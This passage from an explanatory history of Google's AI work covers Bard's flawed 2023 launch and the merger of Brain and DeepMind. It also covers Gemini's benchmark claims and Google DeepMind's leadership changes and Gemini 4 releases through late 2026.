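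The Reuters report and the Paris event came so close together that Wednesday's share price can't show how much each contributed to the fall. Tremblay's post had made the mistake public a day earlier, but that doesn't help much because few investors follow astrophysicists on Twitter. Thursday is a little more informative, because the shares kept falling when the telescope story was no longer new. That looks more like investors rethinking Google's position against Microsoft than reacting to one sentence. One fund strategist told Reuters that people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would be a "formidable competitor" to Google's main business.

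The mistake probably still mattered because it suggested that Google was rushing. A few days earlier, Alphabet's shares had dropped only 2.8% after it reported disappointing earnings. Investors evidently cared a great deal about who was ahead in AI, and Google did not appear to be leading with an untested chatbot whose first advertisement contained a wrong answer.

### The mistakes in Microsoft's demonstration

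Bing made more mistakes than Bard, and made them in Microsoft's demonstration itself, but Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% on the day of the event. When a Microsoft executive asked Bing for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, it gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, when the report said 3.9%. It also said that Gap expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage, when Gap expected them to fall. Bing then gave the wrong operating margin for another clothing company, Lululemon.

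This seems to support what Jeff Dean had told Google's staff in December, that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt a smaller company. (Microsoft isn't small, but it had far less to lose in search.) The evidence is limited, though, because investors reacted to Bard's error before anyone had noticed Bing's mistakes. Gordon reported that an independent researcher, Dmitri Brereton, published those about a week later.

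The Monday after the share price fell, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had hesitated because of mistakes like Bard's, since nobody wants to release a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". This agrees with what Zoubin Ghahramani had said before ChatGPT existed. By February, though, it was also a convenient excuse for being late, and Google was going ahead with Bard's release anyway.

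Alphabet later more than recovered the loss. By November 2025 its value was approaching $4 trillion, according to Fortune (2025), nearly three times its value just before the Paris event.

### "Rushed, botched"

Google employees harshly criticised the announcement on Memegen, an internal site where they post jokes about the company. They called it "rushed, botched, and un-Googley", according to CNBC reporting cited in Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*. Some hadn't known the Paris event was happening. Business Insider India quotes a popular post that began: "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic." Another post said that "rushing Bard to market in a panic" had confirmed the market's fear about Google.

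Some of this anger was about other things, such as the 12,000 jobs Alphabet had cut the month before. The "Dear Sundar" post complained about both the layoffs and the launch. Still, the people posting knew how Google normally launched products, and they thought this launch looked hurried.

Google already had the technology behind Bard, but its decision to turn it into a public product that winter was a reaction to ChatGPT. An internal memo that CNBC saw in January, quoted by Quartz, told the LaMDA team to prioritise "a response to ChatGPT" and said that this work "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term. It gave "As a result of ChatGPT" as the reason. Pichai denied that Bard was a knee-jerk reaction and said that Google had been working deeply on AI for a long time. LaMDA shows that Google had done that work, but this doesn't establish that the launch wasn't a reaction.

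### Bard meets the public

Google opened Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who joined a waiting list. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one ChatGPT had launched with, and Bing was already running on it.

Google had tried to lower expectations in several ways. It called Bard an experiment, and a notice under the text box warned of "inaccurate or offensive information". Bard had its own web page, separate from the search engine, and offered three versions of each answer and a button for searching Google instead. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that in early March the product's head had told employees that Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Yet the February advertisement had shown Bard answering a factual question, which is what people use a search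 engine for. Pichai admitted to Newton and Roose that Google had tried to steer users towards creative requests and that the message was "slightly maybe lost".

Keeping Bard separate from search fits both main explanations for Google's earlier delay, because it kept unreliable answers away from people who expected reliable ones and left the pages with advertisements unchanged. But it also gave up an advantage. The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan had pointed out in February that Google didn't need to win users for a chatbot the way OpenAI did, because it could add one to its existing search box.

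The reception was lukewarm. Roose's Twitter feed had filled with screenshots of ChatGPT the previous winter, but he noticed little interest in Bard there. Newton thought that many people who tried both were unsure Bard was as good. These are two journalists' impressions after ten days, and part of the difference was novelty, since by March a chatbot was no longer a surprise. Pichai didn't dispute the reaction, saying it was "not surprising to me" before comparing Bard to a souped-up Civic.

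Though he defended the small model as a precaution, he promised in the same interview to upgrade Bard to a PaLM model within days. The Decoder reports that the new version, which was better at logic and mathematics, was released alongside the podcast, so the small model had been in use for only about ten days. Google may have planned the release in stages and found nothing alarming in the first stage. But in February it had given a plainer reason for using the smaller LaMDA, which was that it needed "significantly less computing power" and could therefore serve more users.

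Google added programming help to Bard in April. On 10 May it moved Bard to the more efficient PaLM 2 and extended it to 180 countries, excluding those in the European Union. Google tried to launch there in June, but the Irish data protection regulator first wanted an assessment of the risks to people's privacy, and Bard launched there in July. The Wall Street Journal reported that by December Bard was averaging around 220 million visitors a month.

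That was a respectable number for a product with such a poor start, though Google could advertise it to more than a billion users of its other services. In May 2026 Google said the chatbot, since renamed Gemini, had 900 million regular users, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

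## How two laboratories became one Gemini programme

When ChatGPT came out, Google was funding two separate attempts to build a powerful general-purpose model. Jeff Dean was helping to steer PaLM and its successor, PaLM 2, in California, while Oriol Vinyals was leading similar work at DeepMind in London. In a May 2026 conversation that appears in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean said he had written a half-page memo arguing that Google was splitting its best ideas and its computing power between teams that weren't really collaborating.

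Pooling the computing power would have helped less than one might expect. At six operations per parameter per token, DeepMind's Chinchilla took

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations,

and Gopher had the same budget. Together they used a little under half as much as PaLM. If Google had spent all three budgets on one model, it would have had about one and a half times PaLM's computing. By DeepMind's own rule, the best model for that budget would have been only about a fifth larger than the best one for PaLM's. Final training runs are only part of what a laboratory spends, though. Researchers also run many smaller experiments, and the two laboratories probably repeated some of each other's.

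Dividing the research between two labs may have done more harm. About a week before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published its finding that large models needed far more training text. That was too late for Brain to change how it trained PaLM, but a joint team might have known in time.

### The decision to merge

James Manyika told Wired that he had urged Pichai to combine the laboratories months before ChatGPT's release. Dean, Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, later took a plan to the board. Google chose the name Gemini for the joint model over Titan. Dean says the name refers to twins, meaning the two laboratories.

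The joint project started before the merger. Vinyals dates it to early 2023. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff on 20 April, Hassabis (2023) wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". That day Google announced that Brain and DeepMind would become a single unit, Google DeepMind.

Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would be chief executive of the new unit. Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the larger division that Brain had belonged to, and reported to Pichai. Dean's first project was to be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. The rest of Google Research stayed separate, under Manyika.

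DeepMind's leaders gained more from the merger than Brain's did. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's research leaders, would chair a new scientific board with members from both laboratories. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had defended Google's caution just before ChatGPT's release, would report to him. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cited two people familiar with the change who said that Dean was moving out of management. Google called his new role "elevated".

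### Would Google have merged them without ChatGPT?

If Manyika's memory is right, the idea came first. He told the story after Gemini had made the merger look wise, and Dean's memo is still unpublished, so it is hard to check what either man foresaw. But the technical work also suggests an earlier start. Dean says that Pathways, an older Google project, already aimed at one large model that could do many tasks, work with many kinds of data and use only some of its parts for each task. According to the paper on the first Gemini models, the way they process images drew on Flamingo, from DeepMind, and on CoCa and PaLI, from Google's own researchers. All three systems date from 2022, before ChatGPT.

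On the other hand, Google had kept DeepMind separate for nine years, and it did not follow Manyika's advice to merge the two laboratories until ChatGPT had been out for almost five months. Merging was unpleasant because it meant choosing one head for two proud research groups, and companies tend to put off decisions like that until something forces them to act.

Google did not mention OpenAI when it announced the merger. It said the reason was that progress was "faster than ever before", and Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. Alba and Love described the merger more bluntly as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Kavukcuoglu said in 2026 that both organisations had acted "with great urgency".

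Google would probably have built a joint model eventually even without ChatGPT, because training was becoming too expensive to do twice. It might have done so a year or more later, perhaps as a collaboration between two laboratories that kept their own heads. The public might not have been able to use the result, because Google had already withheld LaMDA and combining the laboratories would not by itself have changed that policy.

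### What researchers gave up

Employees reported that Gemini took computing power away from other research. That was partly the point of the merger, since pooling a limited supply of chips for one project leaves fewer for others. It was still a loss for researchers who had joined to work on something other than language models.

They also reported tighter limits on what they could publish. The Gemini paper is less open than the LaMDA paper. It gives parameter counts only for the smallest models, which run on phones. For the largest models, it says only that the team used DeepMind's method to choose the amount of training text. Google had already withheld such numbers for PaLM 2, so competition with OpenAI probably explains this better than the merger does.

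The eight-hour time difference between London and California was a more ordinary difficulty. Dean called it "never a recipe for easy collaboration", but thought the team had handled it well. Noam Shazeer, who had returned to Google and become one of Gemini's leaders, said that one unified team was much better than "five small, fragmented ones". He had been running his own company when Google merged the laboratories, so he was judging only how the merger turned out.

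### The first Gemini models

Google announced Gemini in December 2023, about eight months after the merger. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) described three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for everyday use at lower cost, and Nano for phones. Nano came in two versions, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The team trained both by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

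The Gemini Team trained one model on text, images, audio and video together from the beginning. A common alternative for making a language model understand pictures is to train it on text first and attach an image system afterwards. Gemini receives video as a series of frames placed among the words, and sound through a speech model that preserves features a transcript would lose. At the start, the team was unsure whether a model trained on all four could match models built for one kind of data.

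Training Ultra took chips in several data centres, linked by Google's own network. With so many machines, some were always failing. For earlier models, Google had periodically saved the state of the training run to storage and gone back to the last saved copy after a failure. This time it kept spare copies in the memory of other machines, so training could resume almost at once. The share of time spent on useful new work rose from 85% to 97%. The team also expected that every week or two a chip would produce a wrong result without warning, and had to build ways of repeating calculations to find the faulty chip.

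### Did Gemini beat GPT-4?

The paper's main claim was that Ultra had the best result on 30 of 32 tests: 10 of 12 for text, and all 20 for images, video and speech. In its tables, the two exceptions were HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which GPT-4 was well ahead, and a test of summarising articles in several languages, on which Google's own PaLM 2 did better.

The count of 30 is somewhat generous. On two of the image tests, the paper's table lists a higher score for PaLI-X, an older Google model. PaLI-X had been fine-tuned for those tests and Ultra had not, so comparing the two would have been unfair to Ultra. Still, on these two tests Ultra had the best result only among models without such training.

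Some of the main text results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with 32 sampled lines of reasoning | 90.04 | 87.29 |
| MMLU, with five examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard, varied reasoning | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval, programming | 74.4 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 87.8 | 95.3 |

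DeepMind had used MMLU, a 57-subject exam, to compare Chinchilla with Gopher. Google said that Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on the exam, and the test's creators put the experts' score at 89.8%. Which model scored highest depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

For the higher score, Ultra wrote out 32 separate lines of reasoning for each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, the system gave that answer. Otherwise, it gave the answer the model rated most likely without any reasoning. The team used a separate set of questions to choose how much agreement to require. With the older method, which puts five example questions and answers in the prompt, Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 and well below the human experts.

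The first set of figures is closer to the best each model could do with plenty of computing, and the second is closer to what someone gets by asking once. Ultra gained more than six points from the elaborate method and GPT-4 gained less than one, so Google had good reason to lead with the first set. Google tested GPT-4 itself for the first comparison and used OpenAI's published score for the second.

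Several of the other wins were by a point or less. The GSM8K comparison is also less clear than it appears. According to the text, both models used the same technique, but the table lists different ones. Small changes in training can also shift such scores considerably. When the team trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web pages related to the HellaSwag test, its score rose to 96.0% with one example in the prompt, above the 92.3% the team measured for GPT-4. The team left that result out of its main comparison and called for better tests.

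Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 seem about level on text, with Gemini ahead on images. This was a big improvement for Google. PaLM had solved 58% of the GSM8K problems twenty months earlier, and PaLM 2 later solved 80%. But GPT-4 had been public for almost nine months when the merged laboratory caught up with it.

In February 2024 Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini, the name it already used for its models. After Bard's weak reception, the company had little reason to keep the old name.

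### In front, then behind again

The strongest evidence for the merger came two years later, when Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in December 2025. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes OpenAI's alarm to Gemini's test results and rapid user growth.

Google did not keep its lead. In May 2026 Pichai promised the next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Google missed that date and another in July, and the model "never came out" (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google kept releasing smaller models, but by August the best of them was behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory.

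Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected programming. One said that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors worked on models that write code and carry out long tasks. If so, Google was still responding to ChatGPT after its competitors had moved on. The merger may have made the mistake more serious, because Google no longer had a second laboratory that might have set different priorities. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding.

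The engineers also described exhaustion. One had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out when every week is an emergency. These accounts come from a few anonymous employees at an unhappy moment, but the departures of Gemini's leaders are public. Three of the four leaders in the May conversation had left or announced their departure by early August. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June.

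On 5 August Hassabis gave up daily management and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, including Gemini, and now reports to Pichai, though he does not have the title of chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean left the same day to start a company with Vinyals and two other senior researchers, with Alphabet as an investor. Google said Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

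The 2023 merger had put Google's Californian researchers under a chief in London. Kavukcuoglu works in California, and employees told Nolan that power was moving there. Google denied this, saying that the unit would keep its research autonomy and most of its leaders would stay in London.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", and blamed departures and poor use of computing power. But in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that the Gemini chatbot had more than 950 million monthly users.

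### Gemini 4

The verdict on the models was out of date within two months. On 30 September Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of security specialists. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and put Google back among the top three laboratories (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anonymous employees had told Bloomberg that the model disappointed them in internal tests, but Google called their account inaccurate. Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October.

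Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that a stronger version, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in the company's rankings later that month. It also came second at programming, where Google had long been weak. By the time Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon ranked third overall, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but scored a point higher than Fable at programming.

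The August reorganisation explains little of Google's recovery. Google had said that it was already training Gemini 4 before the change, and Argon appeared only eight weeks after it. The merged laboratory had missed its dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it also did much of the work on the model behind the recovery.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported on 2 December, in *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌*, that Google had since moved several AI product teams into Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's recent releases included programming tools, voice software, a video editor and new Gemini models.
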